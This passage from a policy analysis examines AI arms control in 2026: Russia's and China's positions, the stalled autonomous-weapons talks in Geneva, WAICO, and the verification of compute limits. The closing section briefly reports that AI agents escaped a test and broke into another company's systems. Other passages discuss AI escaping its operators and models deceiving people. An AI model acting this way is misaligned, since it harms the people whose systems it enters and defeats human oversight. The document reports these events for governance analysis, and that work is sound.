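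Each side could still choose to stay within the old limits. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 12 February that Russia would do so as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). But when reporters asked about an informal six-month extension, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

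Peskov also said in February that both governments saw a need for talks as soon as possible. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told a Moscow conference that no such talks were under way and that they would require a change in American policy towards Russia, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). In September Peskov called talks "long overdue". The promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks, made at the Shenzhen summit in November, is one sentence in a declaration that also covers oil supplies and the International Criminal Court (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

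The day after the summit, Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with Washington alone or with China as well. He added that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. That position could give Moscow a reason to discuss military AI, though he did not mention it by name. It could also delay an agreement on any one subject until the governments had settled several others.

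On 2 December Peskov said that relations with Washington were not moving at all, because the United States had not lifted any sanctions or returned seized Russian property, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The United States also has less capacity to carry out a new treaty than it once did. The Federation of American Scientists points to funding cuts at the State Department and other agencies that would help to implement one.

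### Which of these failures better verification would prevent

Better verification of AI would help most against **hidden cheating** like Biopreparat. Soviet leaders could expect to get away with a very large programme because no outsider had a right to visit it. A state planning to train a forbidden model on 100,000 chips would face a much greater risk of discovery if inspectors tracked chips from the factory and metered the large data centres. Inspectors could still miss a run on 1,000 chips unless a defector like Pasechnik came forward.

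A treaty needs a way to respond to cheating as well as a way to prove it. American intelligence detected Russia's 9M729 missile, but five years of accusations did not get Russia to give it up. Better verification, such as inspections of the missile's fuel tank and engine, would have helped to settle the facts. In an AI treaty, a tamper-resistant record of what a cluster of chips had computed could serve the same purpose, and might persuade countries that distrust American intelligence. But the treaty's members would still have to agree on a punishment.

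Verification can do least about **open departure**. Everyone knew that Russia had closed its nuclear sites to inspectors, that the United States had left Open Skies, and that New START would expire. Better sensors would not have changed Putin's view of the war in Ukraine or Trump's wish to include China. The American exit from the INF Treaty was partly an open departure of this sort, since Trump's officials complained about China's missiles as well as Russia's.

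Verification can provide warning, but less of it for AI than for nuclear weapons. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, but Putin avoided that clause by suspending the treaty instead, which took effect within about a week. American satellites could still watch Russia's missile silos and submarine bases. If a state suspended an AI treaty in the same way, sent the inspectors home and promised to respect the limits, satellites would show only that its data centres were still running, and a large data centre could complete an illegal run within hours.

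One possible safeguard is to build chips that stop working unless inspectors regularly renew the chips' permission to run. A government that expelled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips. The technology is still at the research stage. China and Russia would also have to give foreigners the power to switch off their data centres, a much larger concession than letting them count the chips.

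## Military AI talks and Russia's position up to November 2026

While the nuclear treaties were lapsing, diplomats in Geneva were trying to write a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets on their own. These weapons need far less computing power than the largest AI models, so the talks are an imperfect guide to how Russia and China would respond to a limit on training runs. But both countries have taken part for over a decade, and in November 2026 Russia had to decide whether to allow negotiations on binding rules.

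### Twelve years without a treaty

The talks come under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). They can add a protocol for each new type of weapon and have adopted five so far. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, they again failed to adopt binding controls on autonomous weapons, according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022).

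States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes the choice as between new rules and the existing laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. In its papers for the talks, Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control.

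The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they aren't binding. In December 2023, 152 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons. Russia and three others voted against, and 11 states, including China, abstained. In October 2026, a resolution calling for negotiations won 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, five states voted against, this time including the United States, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China and eight others abstained.

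The Assembly has also begun to discuss military AI more broadly. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), governments and campaigners met in Geneva for three days in June 2026, the first such gathering under the UN. The meeting was an "informal exchange", so participants did not have to agree to anything.

A group of government experts finished three years of work for the CCW on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the group's final report "significantly watered down", but says a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules. The group's report listed elements that a future agreement might contain, and the review conference in November was to decide what to do with them.

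### The review conference of November 2026

Russia began blocking business before the conference opened. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosives left behind after wars, ended without adopting an agenda. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, this was because Russia wanted to restrict observers. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted their session to end if any member complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

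Russia did the same when the review conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and proceedings halted before noon. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, sent delegates into closed informal consultations. Campaigners told the news agency AFP that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The Russian delegate promised Thöni his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

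Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that members negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that a clear majority backed the idea early in the week, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Washington had proposed spending five years on an instrument that would not be binding. Løvold traces the text as it changed:

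| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
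| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", with prohibitions and restrictions but no settled legal status |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty made most of the overnight concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By 2 a.m. they had given up any assurance that the result would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were dropped. Delegates said informally that the Russian team claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

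Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account is hearsay, but other sources support its outline. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), confirms the seven-country proposal, its failure, and the promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), from the Paraguayan outlet ABC Color, says that countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Løvold is the only source for the order of the drafts and the Russian objection to "negotiate".

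The United States bears part of the responsibility. Løvold says that it and Russia both gradually weakened the text, in September and again in November, and ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument. The Associated Press reports complaints against both powers but says advocates blamed that week's obstruction largely on Russia. Løvold says the last two deletions responded to Russian objections. The United States may have been willing to accept the 2:00 text, or content to let Russia object.

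Under the final mandate, experts have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". A mandate worded this way can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and Russia signed the resulting binding treaty in 2025. The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle than the mandate's wording, because Russia or the United States could block a protocol in 2028 as easily as they blocked the mandate in 2026.

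The cybercrime convention suggests that Russia has no general objection to binding treaties on technology. The convention helps governments collect evidence from each other and gives nobody a right to inspect Russian computers. A protocol on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't have involved inspectors either, since none of the CCW's existing protocols does. It would also have been hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that doesn't, and engineers can turn one into the other by changing the software.

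Putin's last offer on New START suggested that Moscow objected less to limits than to inspectors. In Geneva, however, it refused to negotiate limits even though inspections were unlikely. The g term in the earlier inequality may explain the difference. Russia already had all the long-range warheads it needed, so it would have given up little by extending the limits for a year. But it is still fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal, and better autonomous drones could help it win.

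### What China would ban

China's position is harder to pin down. The Straits Times quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, who calls it "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It also gave the experts in Geneva a paper listing five features of the weapons it had in mind:

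- The weapon is lethal.
- It acts without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing. It would allow a drone that hunts for tanks by itself, as long as its operator could call it back. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China could support this ban and give up very little.

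China could do something similar with an AI treaty by agreeing to prohibit systems that escape human control, but defining them so that no planned Chinese model would qualify. A limit in FLOP would be harder to evade this way, because inspectors can estimate FLOP without having to judge how the system behaves.

It is unclear which drafts China supported in November. News reports do not name it among the main blockers, but because Russia and the United States both resisted, China did not have to show whether it would have accepted a binding protocol. It was in much the same position in 2001, when the United States rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons.

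### The summits on responsible military AI

Since 2023, governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which produce political declarations. China endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to join other delegates in adopting a non-binding promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control (GZERO Media, *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 2024). The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Experts consulted by GZERO Media said China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided saying so officially and directly. But two months after the summit, Xi agreed with US President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

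A third summit followed in Spain in February 2026. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China, the United States, Israel and Russia did not sign its declaration. A commission advising the summits had recommended a permanent dialogue on military AI and a ban on letting AI authorise nuclear strikes. By then, the Trump administration had promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in its security strategy, and the Pentagon had adopted a plan to bring in AI faster.

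The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because an enemy with fewer scruples could exploit any limits they put on their own forces. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries hesitate too. A declaration cannot solve the problem Brekelmans describes, since it gives governments no way to check on their rivals. But the refusals are still discouraging, because a state that declined to sign even a declaration will probably be slower to sign a treaty.

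### Rules made in Moscow

Five days after the Geneva conference ended, Putin gave his speech about the "black October" of cyberattacks and called for Russian models and Russian rules. This is consistent with his diplomats' argument that each state should set its own rules on weapons. Alimov's complaint in October about American "super intelligence" reflects the same wish not to depend on Washington. The attacks had apparently not persuaded Moscow to let its delegates in Geneva negotiate, although a treaty on autonomous weapons would have done little to prevent them.

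Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund and often deals with the Trump administration on Putin's behalf, has said that AI development cannot be held back. Putin said much the same in 2024. If Russian leaders believe this, they will see a cap on training runs as futile. They might still accept rules on how governments use AI, such as a promise not to use it to attack each other's power grids. Putin's 2023 remark about a future agreement is at least as consistent with such rules as with a cap.

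The closest Putin has come to discussing loss of control is his remark in that speech about cunning AI agents, which he treated as a matter for Russian regulation. No senior Russian official seems to have proposed any checks on AI or said which ones Moscow would accept.

A practical weakness of this position is that a Russian law can restrain Russian agents but not an American or Chinese system that escapes its operators and spreads through Russian networks. A government that takes that danger seriously needs some influence over foreign laboratories, and Russia is too far behind to get it by competing. This gives Moscow a reason to want a treaty that binds the United States and China, as the earlier inequality suggested, but it would have a reason to admit inspectors only if those two countries made that a condition.

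### Whether a treaty needs Russia

Countries have made arms treaties without the great powers before. After CCW members failed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, a group of governments wrote their own convention outside the CCW in 2008. Uppsala University (2026) recommends the same route for autonomous weapons, with a deadline and decisions by vote. It notes that 111 states signed the convention, although the United States, Russia and China did not. It argues that the treaty has damaged the reputation of those who use cluster munitions, but concedes that Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly.

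Russia's absence has since led some members to leave these treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland have also left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they wanted every available weapon against a possible Russian attack. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, the ban would probably be weakest in the same countries.

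A treaty on frontier AI needs fewer members, because few countries can train the most advanced models. The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips, so an agreement between them would cover more chips than one among 111 states that left them out. How much Russia's absence would matter depends mainly on the treaty's compute limit. Sberbank's 9,000 processors could perhaps reach the MIRI limit in about three days, but would need almost 11 months to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A treaty with the higher limit could therefore work without Russia for some time, but one as strict as the MIRI draft might not stop a determined Russian project.

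The danger would also grow as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, as it has recently, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now will produce a model that would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. Russia could therefore become a greater risk without buying new chips, and its researchers would be free to do the efficiency research that the MIRI draft forbids its members to do.

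**Hosting other people's computers** is a more serious problem than Russia's own industry. A company could move to Russia to escape the treaty, and a government that had signed it could rent computers there to hide a run. Russia would have enough electricity, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, a small fraction of a large nuclear reactor's output. Satellites would probably notice the building, but inspectors could not enter it, and bombing a nuclear power's territory would be extremely dangerous.

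The members could still control the supply of chips. Russia cannot make advanced ones in large numbers, so a big data centre there would need imported or smuggled chips. If China joined, registered its chips and stopped exporting them to Russia, Russia's absence would leave a fairly small gap. If China stayed out, the treaty would already have failed for other reasons. Members might still send existing chips to outsiders before inspectors had counted them, so a new treaty would need to freeze those exports before it had a full register.

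In the earlier hypothetical figures, a state that has been through a loss-of-control shock gains 14 from the treaty and loses 9, including 2 from possible cheating. If a Russian refuge raised the chance of undetected cheating from 20 per cent to 30, the loss would rise to 10. The state would still sign, because its decision changes only when that chance reaches 70 per cent. A state that hasn't had such a shock already refuses to sign, so Russia doesn't affect its decision.

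If the treaty relied on the UN Security Council to punish violators, as international nuclear inspection partly does, Russia could use its veto to protect itself or a friendly government from sanctions. Treaty members could avoid this by agreeing in advance to stop supplying violators with chips and chipmaking equipment, as the MIRI draft provides. Unlike Security Council sanctions, which bind every UN member, these penalties would bind only treaty members, so other countries could keep trading with the violator.

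Including Russia in the founding group would also have a drawback. The MIRI draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, like the CCW. With a seat and the usual veto, Russia could hold up every challenge inspection over a dispute about Ukraine or sanctions, much as it held up a conference on weapons because it objected to the European Union's speeches. The United States and China would find it easier to start without Russia and let it join later, with a vote but no veto. Russia would dislike those terms, but it would have less bargaining power once the treaty was working and China was enforcing the chip controls.

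## What China says it wants from AI governance, and how it is read

Chinese leaders have said far more than Russian ones about international rules for AI. Since 2023 they have issued an initiative and an action plan, founded an organisation that now has 38 members, and warned that people could lose control of AI. They have not offered to let foreigners check what Chinese developers are doing. Some outside observers take this record as a sign that Beijing is willing to negotiate, while others think it is preparing to cheat.

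### The official texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The initiative, which China (2025) later resubmitted to a UN commission, opens by describing AI's risks as hard to predict and giving development and security equal weight. It says developers should keep AI under human control and make it possible to review, monitor and trace their systems, but it does not say who would review them. It also objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a description that fits the American chip restrictions.

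In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls this the most significant result of the two countries' AI diplomacy up to then. The agreement was a shared statement by the two leaders, with no treaty and no way to verify it.

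Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the United States published its plan for winning the AI race. In the plan, China asked for a widely recognised safety framework and for governments to share information about threats. It discussed compute mainly as something the world needs more of, especially in poorer countries.

A year later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But straight after the passage on human control, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which Fortune (2026) links to the American-led restrictions on China's access to technology.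 His most specific promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI centres run with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

| Text | Main promises | Role for the UN | Verification, compute limits or foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Human control of AI and an equal right to develop it | Host talks on an institution to govern AI | None, though systems should be open to review |
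| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | None | None |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | A shared safety framework and more computing infrastructure | Host a scientific panel and a global dialogue | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Measures against loss of control, and help for developing countries | An "important role" | None |

Xi's wording is also less clear than it looks in English. He wants AI to be "secure and controllable", a phrase Chinese regulators have used for more than a decade to describe technology that foreign suppliers cannot spy through or cut off. It can also mean that the Communist Party controls what a chatbot tells people. "Loss of control" is less ambiguous, and Xi probably meant machines escaping their operators, but he mentioned it in only part of one sentence in a speech mostly about development.

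### An organisation without inspectors

Li Qiang also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That day, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Vladimir Putin, among the signatories. Several more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China counted 38 founders.

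The Russian political scientist Anna Sytnik describes the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the newspaper Kommersant. WAICO has two permanent bodies, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and has no inspectorate or permanent body of independent scientists.

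WAICO will work on training, joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Its council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could in theory create a technical one later. The International Atomic Energy Agency also began largely as a way to spread a technology, but its founding statute provided for inspectors. WAICO would have to add inspectors with the consent of members who joined for other reasons. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

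WAICO's relation to the UN is disputed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN has its own scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose terms the General Assembly set in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Sytnik suggests that China wanted another body in addition to these because the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not supply chips, cloud computing or models.

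No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, and neither has India. The United States leads a rival coalition, Pax Silica, meant to secure supplies of chips and AI technology. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Sytnik reports that the US government has drafted a warning that countries joining WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

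China's legislature ratified the agreement the same month, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing. Russia's government has accepted it by decree, the Russian business site Klerk.ru reports. Beijing and Moscow have therefore both committed to a formal international agreement on AI, though not one that limits their AI or lets anyone inspect it. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any authority. That may be true of technical standards, which spread along with the products that follow them, but a limit on training runs needs someone to enforce it.

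### Willing to negotiate, or planning to cheat

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The best argument for this reading is that the statements come from many levels of the state and go back several years. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Both spoke well before the AI incidents of 2026, so those incidents cannot have prompted their remarks. Once Xi has talked publicly about loss of control, it also becomes safer for Chinese officials and scientists to work on it.

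Some of those scientists are worried about the dangers of AI. In 2025 China gained a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026 Yi and Xue Lan, a government adviser and another of the association's leaders, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an Economist article, Chinese diplomats have also floated a pause.

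MIRI wants a treaty and chose the quotations to show promise. They support its claim that China wants to talk, but none mentions foreign inspectors. Stalin's government endorsed inspection in principle in 1946 and then refused the kind that mattered. Beijing has not yet endorsed inspection for AI, even in principle. The safety association cannot commit China to anything either, because it advises and represents the country abroad and has no power to regulate companies.

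Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that China wants arms control for AI, but they think it wants to cheat. They argue that American companies would keep to a treaty because American courts would enforce it, whereas the Communist Party could tell Chinese companies to ignore it. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it secretly sped up. In the earlier inequality, a government that expects to cheat undetected does not give up its gains from racing, so it might sign a treaty even if it saw no danger in AI.

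The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can do this on a huge scale. China's record of nuclear and chemical inspections includes no proven case like it, although Washington has made accusations. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, less than four months after Li Qiang presented his plan for governing AI. Spying does not violate any AI agreement, but it gives other governments a reason to be careful about what they show China.

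Their claim that verification is almost impossible is weaker. It appears in the middle of the article, which a footnote credits largely to Claude, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights, talent or electricity. But they also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including ones already in circulation, which would require American officials to find and count many of the same chips that treaty inspectors would. They argue more convincingly that the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, help with a cyberattack, a difference that counting chips would not reveal.

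Their theory is also difficult to disprove, because they can interpret China's refusal of a treaty as evidence that it wants to race and its acceptance as evidence that it wants to cheat.

### Suspicion of a stronger rival

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offers a third explanation in the Economist article. He says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a rival whose technology is better. They also remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed after Britain defeated China in 1842. These treaties opened Chinese ports, took Chinese territory and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. Officials who know this history worry that an AI agreement could slow China down or lock it into second place.

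An AI inspectorate would raise the same sensitive issue. Arms inspectors normally have legal immunity while they work, and under the MIRI draft Americans in Chinese data centres would decide whether a training run could go ahead. Chinese inspectors would do the same in America, which no 19th-century treaty allowed. But a Chinese official might still ask which country's technology the rules were protecting. The Economist reports that some in China suspect American laboratories of using safety to control how AI develops, or of asking for safety data to steal technical secrets.

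The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, fit Zhao's explanation well. Washington sent senior security officials and technical experts. Beijing sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests instead that China's stated concern about safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". The talks fit his view too, since a government that was only performing would also avoid technical details. But the people who described the talks to a journalist were probably on the American side, and Chinese officials might describe them differently.

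### Which facts fit

If MIRI is right, China will probably be willing to discuss how a limit would work, and may accept some checks. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, it will probably push for strict limits with weak inspection. If Zhao is right, it will probably avoid detailed bargains with Washington while it is behind, and prefer forums where every country has a vote.

None of the official texts proposes a cap on training, although one should appeal to China, which is short of chips and would give up less computing than the United States. This fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's view, since a government that wanted arms control in order to slow America down would presumably ask for some. It also fits poorly with MIRI's. In Geneva, China asked for chips rather than limits, as a country would if it mainly wanted to catch up.

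**State investment** shows the same priority. In 2024 the government created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the chip industry, and Xinhua puts the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. But this is weak evidence of what China would do under a treaty, because a government is unlikely to stop investing before its rival has agreed to stop too.

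**Rules on AI models** show that Beijing is willing to restrict its own companies. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. Officials therefore already have files on many of the models and firms that a treaty would cover. But the rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without breaking these rules, and a treaty would have to regulate that kind of training.

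**The party's wish for control at home** could lead it to support a treaty or to oppose one. A party that tolerates no rival centre of power has good reason to fear an AI system it cannot control. For the same reason, it would dislike foreigners interviewing Chinese engineers in private or offering asylum to people who report violations, as the MIRI draft proposes.

Zhao's explanation fits these facts best, and it also accounts for WAICO, where China has one vote like every other member and the United States is absent. China did join the Chemical Weapons Convention and sign the test-ban treaty when it was much weaker than the United States, but it negotiated both alongside dozens of other countries. American officials favour a bilateral deal on AI because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. A bilateral deal makes sense for enforcement, but Beijing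 may find it the least comfortable form of agreement. The veto that the MIRI draft gives China would help, since none of the unequal treaties gave it one.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Yi Zeng may be sincerely frightened, diplomats may be suspicious, and security officials may already be thinking about how to evade a treaty. Beijing's demand for chips could also be ordinary bargaining, whatever its history.

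A better test will come if China catches up. If Zhao is right, Beijing would then be more willing to sign, since it would no longer be accepting second place. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, it would lose interest, because slowing everyone down helps only the country that is behind. China was only a few months behind in the summer of 2026, so the test may not be far off. But Beijing's commitment could be least reliable just when it is most willing to sign, because if China made its own advanced chips, the other members could no longer punish it for leaving the treaty by cutting off supplies.

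### How Chinese officials would handle inspectors

Even if Xi signed the treaty, thousands of other officials would have to carry it out. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would halt work towards superintelligence for 20 years and rely on independent national regulators with the power to shut down training runs, prosecute the people responsible and dissolve companies. An analyst who examined how the proposal would work under China's system of government thought that regulators there could not be as independent as the proposal requires, because party leaders, provincial governments and favoured companies would all pressure them.

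Regulators without independence can still be powerful. In November 2020, Chinese officials stopped the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. They could stop a training run just as abruptly if the leadership wanted them to. But enforcement in China often comes in short campaigns, and a treaty would need consistent enforcement for years.

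Provincial officials are a separate problem because the central government rewards them for growth and investment, and a large data centre brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Officials in Anhui, home of the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou, which has many cloud computing centres, could have similar reasons to protect their firms.

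Companies might also deceive Beijing without any official's help. A laboratory could train several models below the legal limit, some on smuggled chips, then combine them into a stronger system after passing its audit. Internal review boards would be unlikely to stop it. Oversight bodies at the shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, were too weak to prevent it from building an app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

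China's civilian nuclear industry is the most encouraging model. International inspectors there work with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the country's nuclear safety regulator. Neither is independent of the party, but both are competent, and the inspectors can compare their records with the material on site. An AI treaty could similarly require competent Chinese officials whose work outsiders can check, without requiring that they be independent. The international body could also supply monitoring equipment and train local staff to use it, which would give its own staff a diplomatically acceptable reason to enter provincial data centres.

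All of this relies on the central government to discipline everyone below it. The party has committees inside many technology companies, and they could report an illegal training run to Beijing faster than any foreign inspector would find it. Such central control would make accidental or local violations less likely. But the same committees could help Beijing organise and hide a violation of its own, so inspectors would still need evidence that did not come through Chinese officials.

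Suppose inspectors found 5,000 unregistered chips in Guizhou. Beijing might have hidden them, or a company might have smuggled them in under a provincial official's protection, without Beijing's knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg would expect that Beijing had hidden them, and many members of the US Congress probably would too. If the treaty treated every such discovery as a decision by the Chinese state, it might collapse within a year. But the treaty would do little to deter violations if Beijing could always blame people in Guizhou. As a compromise, inspectors could seal the chips at once and give Beijing a fixed time to find out who owned them, with penalties if it happened again.

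## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China talks that followed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI accidents. Over the previous five months, an American model had alarmed banks with its skill at finding security flaws, and AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The two governments had planned much of the diplomacy before the agents escaped, and neither has accepted limits on AI or inspections, so these events only partly match the predictions of people who hoped a shock would push governments to agree.

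### A run of small shocks

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that by mid-May the model had exposed major software vulnerabilities and banks were making urgent repairs. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system. The fear was of misuse, since nobody had lost control of the model. Beijing could also see Mythos as a sign that an American company had pulled further ahead.

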